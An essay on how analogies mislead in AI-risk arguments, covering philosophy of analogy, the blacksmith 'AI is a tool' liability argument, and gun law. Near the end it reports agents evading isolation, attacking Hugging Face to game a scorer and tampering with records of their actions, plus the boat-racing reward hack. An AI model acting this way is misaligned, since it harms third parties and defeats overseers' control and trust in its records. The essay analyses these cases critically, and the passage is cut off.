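# Analogies in arguments about AI risk, and when they mislead

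## How an argument by analogy works and how to test one

In an argument by analogy, someone notes that a less familiar thing resembles a familiar one and infers that the two are alike in some further way. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue this way, partly because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet, whereas hammers, guns, bombs and viruses have long histories. The blacksmith argument is typical. A blacksmith who sells a hammer is not to blame if the buyer kills someone with it. AI is a tool like the hammer, so the company that builds it is not to blame for what its users do.

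Philosophers have studied reasoning by analogy since Aristotle, mostly with examples from astronomy, physics and law. These examples are useful here because we know the outcome of many of them.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives roughly this general form: two things, S and T, share certain known features, and S also has a feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something close to it.

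S is the source, the thing we reason from, and T is the target, the thing we reason about. In the blacksmith argument, the hammer is the source, an AI system is the target, and Q is the feature that its maker is not to blame when a user does harm with it. The conclusion includes the word "plausibly" because, unlike the conclusion of a valid deduction, it can be false even when both premises are true. We therefore have to judge how much support the premises give it.

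The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is the list of the source's features that nobody has yet checked in the target. It always includes Q, the feature the argument infers in the target, since nobody would need the argument if they already knew whether the target had Q.

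Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, offered a much-discussed specimen in 1785. He argued from the Earth to the other planets of the solar system:

| | Earth (source) | The other planets (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Orbits the sun and receives its light | Orbit the sun and receive its light |
| | Has a moon | Several have moons |
| | Turns on an axis | Turn on their axes |
| Negative analogy | Goes round the sun in one year | Take more or less than a year |
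| Neutral analogy | Has liquid water | Unknown in 1785 |
| Inferred feature | Supports life | May support life |

The entries for the negative and neutral analogy are only examples, and a reader in 1785 could have added to both lists. Mary Hesse, the British philosopher of science who introduced such tables in 1966, pointed out that they can be read across, to find resemblances between the two things, or down, to look for connections between the features of a single thing, such as a causal link between sunlight and life on Earth. Reid's table shows many resemblances but almost nothing about how the features are connected, such as how having a moon would affect life.

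Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that the planets have inhabitants. Logicians have disagreed about whether his argument supports even that. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive, because so weak a conclusion needs little support. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it, because very little was known about the planets and any of the unknown facts might matter.

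Benjamin Franklin had a longer list in 1749. He counted twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced in the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the crack, the sulphurous smell, and the power to melt metals and kill animals. He knew that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, but not whether it attracts lightning. He thought it probable, given the other twelve similarities. Unlike Reid, he had a conclusion that could be checked, and he used it to propose a test: "Let the experiment be made." In May 1752 experimenters in France carried it out and drew sparks from a tall iron rod under a thundercloud.

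### Why counting similarities fails

A long list of similarities does not by itself make an analogy strong, although Mill came close to the view that it does. He held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. One can turn this idea into a rule. If the source and target have n known similarities, the source has r features that the target lacks, and the target has s features that the source lacks, then we can infer that the target has Q with a degree of support p greater than zero, where p rises with n and falls with r and s.

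The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this rule in order to reject it, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Each swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another, the second matches the first. If a first swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. All of this is also true of line segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so the rule would give us some reason to expect segments of the same length to gather in groups too. We have no such reason, because the logic of "same colour" has nothing to do with why swans flock.

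An extra similarity can make an argument worse. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is very cold, like the lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like the lakes. But cold makes life less likely, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life on Mars today.

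Listing ten ways in which AI resembles a virus does not by itself support the claim that it resembles a virus in an eleventh way. Whether the ten similarities support that claim depends on how they are connected with the eleventh.

### Causes and the differences that matter

Hesse tried to state the connection as a causal condition. The shared features must be what produces Q in the source, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. The swan example clearly fails this test. Aristotle had reasoned in a similar way long before Hesse. He explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it to the saltiness of sweat, and supported the comparison with the causal principle that natural processes such as heating leave a burnt, earthy residue. The principle was wrong, but it was the right kind of support to offer.

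Franklin's analogy fails the causal condition too. He knew of no causal link between his twelve particulars and the attraction to points, only that they were strongly correlated in the laboratory. That was enough to justify an experiment, so the causal condition is too strict if we apply it to every analogy worth considering.

Hesse added a no-essential-difference condition. An analogy fails this condition if the target is known to lack properties or causal relations that are central in the source. Her example was heat, which physicists had long treated as a fluid that runs from hot places to cold ones. The comparison helped them build the theory of heat conduction. But a fluid is conserved, and in the mid-nineteenth century James Joule and others showed that heat is not, because it can be converted into work. From then on, in Hesse's view, the analogy failed the condition.

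Whether a difference between two things is essential to an analogy depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The analogy between heat and a fluid assumes that heat is conserved. This holds well enough when heat spreads along a metal bar without doing work, so the analogy still gives good answers there. It fails for a steam engine, which turns heat into motion.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 theory sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, which he calls the prior association. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The person arguing has to state the connection, because otherwise a critic can't see which features it relies on and look for them in the target.

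A small piece of geometry shows the method at work. Among all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy one might guess that among all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Listing the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles will not help. Look instead at why the result holds for rectangles. If the sides are a and b and the perimeter is P, then a + b = P/2, and the area is

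ab = (P/4)² − ((a − b)/2)²

which is largest when a = b. The reason, in words, is that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

This reason carries over to a box with edges x, y and z, so the analogy succeeds, but the sides of the rectangle correspond to the faces of the box, not its edges. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of the three face areas xy, yz and zx, though not the sum of the edges. The product of the three face areas is (xyz)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the volume is largest when xy = yz = zx, which means x = y = z, a cube.

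Bartha calls the features that the connection relies on critical and the rest secondary. According to Easwaran's review of Bartha's book, *By Parallel Reasoning*, the theory holds that an analogy makes its conclusion plausible if the two things share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any. Secondary features only strengthen or weaken the analogy. Bartha defends this low standard with the example of a woman shopping for a used car. Suppose one car is still on her list, and a second car matches it in something she cares about and, as far as she knows, differs from it in nothing she cares about. Then she has no good reason to strike the second car off. Keeping it on the list doesn't commit her to buying it, and Bartha likewise holds that an analogy shows only that a conclusion deserves investigation. Easwaran accepts this part of the theory but complains that Bartha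 leaves some of the evaluation to "good judgment", which one hoped a theory would replace.

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the search for such a theory is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he recalls some analogies that looked excellent and failed. The dark hollows on the moon resemble seas, and lines on Mars resembled canals, but the moon has no seas and Mars has no canals. Sound and water waves travel in a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light had one too and called it the ether, which physics after Einstein has managed without. In each case the source contained a real causal link (sound does need air to carry it, for example), so applying Hesse's causal condition would not have revealed the problem. People needed knowledge about the target that they didn't yet have.

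In Norton's view, no general rule makes analogies good. Each one depends on a particular fact that is true of both source and target, and we have to investigate whether that fact holds. In 1610, for example, Galileo watched the edge of the sunlight move across the moon and saw bright points appear in the dark ahead of it, then grow and join the lit part. He concluded that they were mountain tops, which on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. According to Norton, this inference works because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Galileo did not need the comparison with Earth, and could as well have thought of a head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

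Once Galileo had that fact, he could work out the heights by geometry. The moon's radius is roughly 1,000 miles, and some peaks lit up when they were still a twentieth of its diameter, or about 100 miles, from the edge of the light. The ray that grazes the surface forms a right angle with the radius at that point, so the peak lies √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles, from the moon's centre. The mountain is therefore between four and five miles high, and Galileo put it at four.

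Engineers test the Reynolds analogy as Norton would expect. The analogy compares how a fluid in a pipe loses momentum through friction with how it loses heat. Its exact form is f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the heat transfer. Heat transfer is much harder to measure than friction, so the equation would save a lot of work if it were true. Engineers check it by measuring both sides, not by weighing similarities against differences. They have found that it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and holds only roughly for turbulent gases.

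The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Norton's account helps least when people most need help, which is when the common fact is itself in doubt. (Bartha, who is a party to the dispute, wrote the entry.) The reply seems correct but incomplete. Galileo could be fairly sure that sunlight travels in straight lines on the moon. Reid had no comparable fact to rely on, and people who compare future AI systems with something older are usually in his position. They still need to know what questions to ask, even if no formula can give them the answers.

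### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The best-known statement of the problem in debates about AI is *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, a June 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In a rerun of the essay, MinibearRex (2012) summarized its point that things that resemble each other on the surface need not work in the same way. Knowing about one thing helps with understanding another only if the two are alike at a deep level.

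Yudkowsky was arguing against people who expected neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units) to become intelligent because the brain is also a network. In a follow-up, *Failure by Analogy* (2008), he asked why they compared their programs with a human brain and not an earthworm's, which also contains neurons. He recalled the inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. An aeroplane would fly just as well if no bird had ever existed. He granted that the Wright brothers studied birds too, but he was fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention them.

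Yudkowsky thought analogy works in some cases. It may work for pushing a log across a river because a log worked last time, and it works very well for mathematicians, who can go back and prove whatever the analogy suggested. It works less well as the things being compared get more complicated and as we understand less about how they work inside.

Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems. Their success does not make the argument from the brain a good one, because it would have applied equally well to the weak networks of the 1980s. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so showing that an analogy fails is not enough to show that the claim it supports is false.

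The economist Robin Hanson objected to the language of surface and depth, arguing in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that a feature is relevant or irrelevant to a purpose. In his example, a hammer and a mask may be a close match as things to hang on a wall, because texture and colour matter there. Colour doesn't help in working out how hard a hammer is to carry, which depends on its weight and bulk. The hammer's length and the fact that it conducts electricity are enough to show that one should not hold it up in a thunderstorm.

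This is Bartha's point in plainer words, and it rules out a common way of arguing about AI. The question of whether AI is like a hammer has an answer only if it specifies the relevant likeness, which here is whatever clears the blacksmith of blame. Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed, because Hanson thought the coming of farming and industry resembled the creation of machine minds in the ways that matter, and Yudkowsky did not.

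### What an analogy can be for

People also use analogies for quite different jobs, and a comparison good enough for one of them may be useless for another.

The most modest use of an analogy is to explain an idea. Teachers say that current runs through a wire as water runs through a pipe. This helps pupils understand circuits because the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance, just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. But the analogy doesn't justify inferring that current will leak from a cut wire as water does from a cut pipe.

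An analogy can also show that something is possible, and one real case of the right kind is enough for that. Showing that something is plausible takes more. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also dull pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed this. The curled tails gave him a reason to test the drug for pain relief, but would have been a poor reason to sell it without those tests.

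An analogy can show that an idea is plausible without showing that it is probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that an idea deserves serious consideration from the claim that it has a particular probability of being true, and warns that one does not easily translate into the other. Estimating a probability from past cases requires a base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. One striking example is not enough to calculate it, because the base rate depends on all the relevant cases, including the dull ones.

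Finally, an analogy can be used to argue that like cases should be treated alike, as lawyers do. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would do harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect what she was drinking. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. But in another 1932 case, a court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. A crane is surely more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the similarity that mattered was whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the product.

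The blacksmith argument is like the arguments in these court cases. Its conclusion is that we should judge AI developers as we judge the smith, and it doesn't predict what AI will do. To test this kind of argument, we have to adapt the causal condition slightly and look for the reason that justifies the verdict in the source, rather than a cause.

### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

An analogy can mislead when it explains a view well and its audience treats it as evidence for that view. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that this happens routinely in discussions of AI. He collected ten examples in which well-known writers and researchers compared AI to an alien species, an octopus, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice, among other things. He has no objection to using these analogies to explain an idea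 or convey someone's view, but he criticizes people for offering and accepting them as arguments. A listener comes away with a vivid, detailed picture of how future AI will behave, although nobody has defended the details. This can happen even when the speaker didn't intend it.

Barnett also argues that people choose comparisons for the effect they want. For example, they compare AI to a hand-reared chimpanzee but never to a golden retriever. He observes that people who worry about AI quickly find the flaws in "AI is like a toaster", and says they should examine their own favourite analogies just as critically. He wants them to argue from detailed claims about AI itself. If they want to use past cases as evidence, he thinks they should search for all the relevant ones and calculate the base rate.

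David Manheim, replying under the essay, questioned the alternative to analogy. The AI systems in dispute do not exist, so nobody can examine them directly. Barnett expected AI systems to fit into human society and largely share its concepts, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and considered it worse than an open analogy, because someone who states an analogy at least shows what the argument rests on. He agreed that analogies are slippery and would be better with concrete predictions attached.

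Manheim is right that every forecast relies on some comparison with what we have already seen, but some comparisons are better than others. An extrapolation takes today's AI as its source and future AI as its target, and the two will share many of their causes if developers keep building systems in much the same way. An octopus and an AI system have no such common origin. The extrapolation can still fail if the methods change or if systems behave differently once they become far more capable, so anyone who makes it needs to explain the causes involved, as with any other analogy.

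Another reader, Chris Leong, thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy, since most people need something concrete. He proposed that people state their analogy alongside a plausible rival, and explain why theirs is better or where AI falls between the two. He said the interview from which Barnett took the chimpanzee analogy had done this, by also discussing AI as a designed tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that hardly any intelligent optimist about AI thinks of it as Google Maps, so the speakers had picked a rival they could easily beat. His answer shows that the rival analogy has to meet the same standard as the favoured one, which I think improves Leong's proposal.

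### Five questions

Put together, these disputes yield five questions to ask of any analogy about AI.

1. What exactly is the conclusion? It may be that something is possible, plausible or probable, or that we ought to treat two cases alike, and each needs different support.
2. What causes the inferred feature in the source? Hesse and Bartha both require an answer. Where the conclusion is a verdict, the question is what justifies it.
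3. Is that cause present in AI? This is Norton's concern, and only facts about AI can settle it.
4. Which differences bear on that cause? The others, however striking, can be left aside.
5. Would a rival analogy, chosen by the same standard, point the other way?

Reid's argument does poorly, even though his conclusion is so weak that it needs little support, because his list of similarities left out liquid water and an atmosphere, which life on Earth depends on. Later research on Mars, as Easwaran recounts it, consisted largely of looking for the causes that Reid had left out. The discovery that Mars lacks them greatly weakened the analogy, and evidence that it had them several billion years ago revived it. The cold stopped counting against Mars when biologists found life in Antarctic ice and rock. The lack of tides may still count against it, because some scientists conjecture that life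 began in tide pools, and the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides. Our own moon provides a rival analogy, because it also receives sunlight, turns on its axis and obeys gravity, but is lifeless.

Franklin does better, though he could not have answered the question about causes. He inferred one definite property and claimed only that it was probable enough to test. He had a dozen effects that appeared together both in the laboratory and in the sky, so a single cause behind both was a reasonable guess. The obvious difference was size, and he could not tell in advance whether it would matter. Gunpowder was a serious rival to electricity as an explanation, because it also flashes, cracks, smells of sulphur, starts fires and bursts things apart, but unlike lightning it does not run along metal.

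## The blacksmith and the hammer: is AI a tool whose user bears the blame?

The blacksmith is a stock example. Speakers replace the hammer with a knife, a pen or a laptop, but they reason in much the same way each time:

1. A smith who forges a hammer or a blade is not to blame for a murder that a customer commits with it.
2. AI is a tool, like the hammer or the blade.
3. So an AI developer is not to blame for the harm that people do with its systems. The users are.
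4. Rules should bind the people who are to blame.
5. So rules should address the uses of AI and not its development.

The comparison with the blacksmith supports only the first three steps. Step 4 is a separate premise that people rarely state, and it is doubtful. Nobody blames an honest pharmacist for a poisoning, but governments have long required pharmacists to record who buys poison. So someone could think AI developers are blameless and still want rules for them.

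### Who argues this way

In the week of the Paris AI summit, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI to a laptop in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025). People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, he wrote, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and the same goes for AI. He therefore prefers the phrase "responsible AI" to "AI safety". He wants to stop harmful applications, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, but objects to locating the danger in the technology itself. He also thinks the choice of words has consequences, because he believes the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley slowed European AI development without making anyone safer.

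The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, used this argument to oppose proposals to license the development of powerful models. He wrote that when someone does something bad with a general-purpose tool, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble", and that anyone may build a computer or make paper without showing that buyers will use it only for good. He later added web browsers, calculators and word processors as examples. He would instead regulate how people use AI, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine.

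Howard gives two further reasons. The first is that an AI model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It can't do harm until somebody connects it to something and uses it, so he concludes that developing a model can't be harmful. The second is that if only a few companies are allowed to work with the full versions of powerful models, they may come to dominate everyone else. Objections to the blacksmith argument don't affect this second reason, because it could be justified even if AI were nothing like a hammer.

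The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later described AI as a "normal technology", made a related argument in "AI safety is not a model property", a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They called the belief that safety is a property of models a myth, and said it had lasted because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. A company could then determine whether a model was safe enough to release. This might not work because a bank and a thief may ask a model for the same polite email to the bank's customers, and no one could tell from the text which of them was asking.

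This claim is about where to look for danger, and it doesn't clear developers of blame. One law teacher who read the essay took its overall point to be that developers must be responsible for ensuring safe use.

### Are artefacts morally neutral?

The general idea behind the argument is what philosophers call the neutrality thesis, which holds that technological artefacts (things people make for a purpose) cannot embody moral values. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) quotes two popular versions. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS, which the military developed for nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas.

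The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis at length in 2014, in an article whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that if artefacts contained moral values, we could observe them, and we can't. When he looks at a road or a bridge, he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. People build things with ends in mind, but in his view the values belong to the people.

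Heyndels answers that Pitt has described artefacts as if they were mere physical objects and left out what they are for. A hammer, unlike a lump of iron, can malfunction because it has a function. Historians and social scientists discover the functions of things by ordinary research, and the intentions behind those functions can be good or bad. The Dutch built sea dikes to protect people from floods, while some cities put spikes on benches to stop homeless people from sleeping there.

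The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued along these lines in 1980. Oxford University Press's *The Ethics of Artifacts* summarizes his view as being that artefacts literally embody their designers' moral and political values, because they were designed on purpose. His best-known example was a set of bridges on Long Island. He said that the planner Robert Moses had them built low out of racial prejudice, to make some places harder to reach by public transport. Other scholars dispute this history. Heyndels points out that the dispute matters less than it seems to, because even an imaginary bridge of this kind would be a counterexample to the thesis that artefacts *cannot* embody values.

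The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person and a thing together form a hybrid agent, so a man holding a hammer is a different agent from the same man with empty hands. He therefore rejected the choice between blaming the person and blaming the thing. He may be right, but his account doesn't explain how to divide the blame between the man and the blacksmith who made the hammer.

The dispute about neutrality doesn't settle whether the smith is to blame, because that depends on his situation and not on the metal. Suppose Pitt is right that steel is neutral and values lie in people. That includes the smith, so he still shares the blame if he forges a blade for a man he knows is planning a murder. If Heyndels is right that a hammer has the value of a useful thing built into it, a smith who sold one to an ordinary customer is still innocent of a murder committed with it.

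### What clears the smith

One way to find the reasons behind a verdict is to change the story until the verdict changes.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses the hammer as a clear case in which the user, not the manufacturer, is responsible for proper use. It makes an exception for a hammer whose head flies off. If the head kills a bystander, the smith is open to blame because nobody chose the death, whereas in the original story the customer did.

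Suppose instead that the smith sells a device that lets one man kill a hundred, and sells it to anyone who asks. Each buyer still chooses what to do with it, but we would expect the smith to be more careful about who buys it than he is with hammers. A hammer adds little to what a murderer could already do, since he could use a rock.

Finally, suppose the customer says before buying the hammer that he is going to kill his brother. The smith could refuse the sale, and he is partly to blame if he doesn't. Ordinarily, a smith knows only that one of his hammers might some day kill someone. He can't tell which one, and he can do nothing about it once the hammer has left the shop.

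So the smith has three excuses: someone else chose the harm, the tool added little, and he could neither foresee nor prevent that particular use. Whether an AI developer has the same excuses depends on the kind of harm.

| | Misuse | Malfunction | An action nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chose the harm | Yes | No | No |
| The tool added little | Depends on the model and the task | Does not arise, as there is no wrongdoer to help | Does not arise, for the same reason |
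| The maker could not foresee or prevent it | Only in part | Rarely, since testing for faults is the maker's job | The kind of action, often no; the particular action, often yes |

### Misuse

The blacksmith argument fits misuse best, because the user has chosen to do harm, as when a swindler has a model write his letters. But a general comparison with hammers can't settle the model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what he could have done without it, since that varies too much between models and tasks.

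The third excuse is weaker for many developers than it is for the smith. A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. Howard describes ChatGPT as a tightly controlled window onto the full model. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, urges people who worry about mental health and child safety to force companies like his to monitor their platforms for such harms and share the data, so he evidently thinks they can. A smith who watched his customers use their hammers would find it harder to plead ignorance. Developers of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, give up this control when they release it, so in that respect they are more like the smith.

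Howard replies that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose device will never do harm, just as a computer maker can't guarantee that no one will email a blackmail threat. That is true, but we can ask for less than a guarantee. Aircraft makers can't promise that no aeroplane will crash, and we still expect them to make crashes rare. If a developer can easily prevent half of some kind of misuse, being unable to prevent the other half doesn't excuse doing nothing. Whether the benefits of the precautions outweigh their drawbacks is a separate question, and Howard thinks the drawbacks of some, above all licensing, are far too great.

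### Malfunction

Ng himself writes that an unsafe aeroplane has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot, and the risk comes from how it was built. He says the same of cars, blenders, dialysis machines and power plants. But he leaves AI off this list, and the only reason he gives is the comparison with laptops.

Some harms from AI surely belong there. Ng counts unsafe medical diagnoses among the harmful applications of AI. A doctor who carefully follows a diagnostic program's instructions and gets a wrong answer resembles the skilled pilot in the bad aeroplane. Ng could reply, often rightly, that the fault lies in the application, which some company built irresponsibly, and not in AI as such. But that company is a maker too, so "user" now refers to a business that sells software instead of the doctor. If the error comes from a model that a hundred such businesses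 have built on, it makes sense to look for the fault in the model.

In *If a hammer was like AI*, the designer Per Axbom (2023) gives a more ordinary example, a touchless soap dispenser that doesn't react to dark skin. The user has done nothing wrong and can't make the dispenser work by learning to use it better. Axbom accepts that AI is a tool, but he objects to the word "just" in "just a tool" because it suggests that all tools are morally alike.

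Blaming the user can also be unfair when the user had little control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Their example is a partly automated car whose driver must watch the road at all times and take over when the car signals. If the signal comes at the last second, or if months of idle watching have dulled the driver's skill, the driver has the authority to steer but not the ability. They think we should then trace responsibility to other people as well, such as the engineers and managers who designed the arrangement. The question hardly comes up with a hammer, because the person swinging it has the responsibility, the authority and the ability.

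### An action nobody asked for

In 2016 Clark and his then colleague Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained, by trial and error, to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It did so without finishing the race, by driving in circles over the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Nobody had asked for this or wanted it, but in one sense the program hadn't malfunctioned, since it was doing very well at what its makers had rewarded.

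The boat did no harm, but the same thing could happen with an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. Someone asks for a result, and the agent takes a harmful step towards it that the person didn't choose and might have forbidden. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay complained that they had left this case out. Another noted that even if safety depends on more than the model's properties, those properties could still be dangerous.

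The case also exposes a gap in Howard's argument. He is right that a model does nothing until someone uses it. But a person can use an agent without choosing everything it does, whereas using a hammer includes choosing what to hit, so an agent's use doesn't show that anyone chose the harm. The gap was easier to overlook in 2023, when Howard was writing, because most people used language models to produce text that a person then read.

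### Harari's knife and Clark's creature

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this objection in Davos in January 2026. He said that a person with a knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he also told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, liked the country and took it over.

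The difference Harari points out between AI and a knife matters because the smith's first excuse is that someone else chose the murder. But his comparison illustrates his claim and isn't evidence for it. The word "decide" also has two meanings here. A system may decide in the thin sense that it selects an action its user didn't specify, as the boat did. Or it may decide in the full sense, as a person does, and deserve blame for deciding badly. The thin sense is enough to show that the user may not have chosen the harm. Blaming the AI itself requires the full sense, which is much harder to establish.

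The full sense would also give developers a new excuse, just as a smith could blame the knife if the knife were a murderer. In Axbom's imaginary example, a hammer's manufacturer does this after an accident, claiming that the hammer has "a mind of its own".

Clark had attacked the idea of AI as a tool in a conference talk in Berkeley in October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair, but when we do, he said, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Anthropic's tests of its latest model had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning that it sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was. Clark imagined a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and remarks that it is a hammer and that this is interesting.

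The hammer's ability to talk has no bearing on blame. If it still hit only what its owner aimed at, the owner would be as guilty as before. Clark more or less agrees. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware or are playing a part. He is scared because something complicated is going on inside them that their makers can't fully explain or predict. He says the makers grow these systems more than they design them.

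Unpredictability doesn't give a developer who agrees with Clark the smith's third excuse, that he couldn't foresee the murder. The smith had no reason to think anything was wrong with his hammers. The developer is like a smith who knows that some of his hammers will move in ways he can't explain, and sells them anyway. That smith can't say in advance what will go wrong, but he can hardly claim to be surprised when something does.

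### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents through a test of how well they could break into software. It then let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done.

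OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, roughly one every six seconds for five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

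Harari's knife analogy fits part of this case. As far as the investigators' account goes, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in, while at least one refused. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour and remember virtuous agents.

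The murderous knife is misleading about the agents' motive, however, because it suggests something that turns on people for reasons of its own. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even when they tampered with records of their own actions. They were trying to fool the scorer. Clark's boat is a closer match than the knife or his mysterious creature, because it also pursued a score in a way its makers hadn't intended. But the boat couldn't leave its game, while the agents reached a real company that had no part in the test.

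Another, more prosaic reading is that people set up a test badly and are responsible for what followed. They gave the agents impossible tasks, failed to keep the agents apart, and had asked them to break into software, though not into Hugging Face. On this reading, talk of agents that decide for themselves distracts from the company that ran them.

Much of this seems right, and nothing in the investigation contradicts it. The agents' behaviour and OpenAI's mistakes can both be among the causes of the attack. But the investigators couldn't say how responsibility should be divided within the company, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Another LessWrong reader wanted investigators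 to have the access and independence of the US agency that examines transport accidents. METR has since called for fuller inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants to know, among other things, whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. If it can, the agents would resemble hammers that were made with a flaw.

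The blacksmith argument still fails on the prosaic reading. It moves blame from the maker to the user, but OpenAI was both, so it is responsible either way. The two roles would be separate if a customer had rented the same agents to test its own software and they had attacked an outside company. The customer would have been the user but wouldn't have chosen the attack, and couldn't have read a message every six seconds to catch it. The customer might still deserve some blame for carelessly setting the task or leaving the agents unwatched, but it would be strange to put all the blame there and none on the company that trained and sold the agents.

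The attack also makes it harder to regulate uses of AI while leaving development alone. Howard distinguished between training a model, which he considered harmless, and using it in a larger system. But the model behind most of the attack was internal to OpenAI. Greenblatt adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. This kind of training involves more than calculating numbers, because the system takes actions with real software while it learns. Howard could reply that running an agent with access to other computers counts as use, wherever it happens, and his proposals include safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Rules about uses would then have to cover what a developer does with a model before it has any customers.

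## Firearms: maker liability and freely downloadable models

People who think a hammer is too harmless a comparison for AI often suggest a gun instead. A gun's user also chooses what to do with it, but most people expect more care from a gun shop than from a hardware shop. English and American judges spent a century deciding, mostly by analogy, which products were like loaded guns.

### From the loaded gun to the car

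In *Dixon v Bell*, an English case of 1816, a man left a loaded gun at his lodgings and sent his servant, a girl of thirteen or fourteen, to fetch it. At his request, the landlord took out the priming, the powder that sets off the charge. The girl later pointed the gun at a small boy, pulled the trigger and injured him. The court held the owner liable because anyone who keeps an instrument of danger must keep it with the utmost care.

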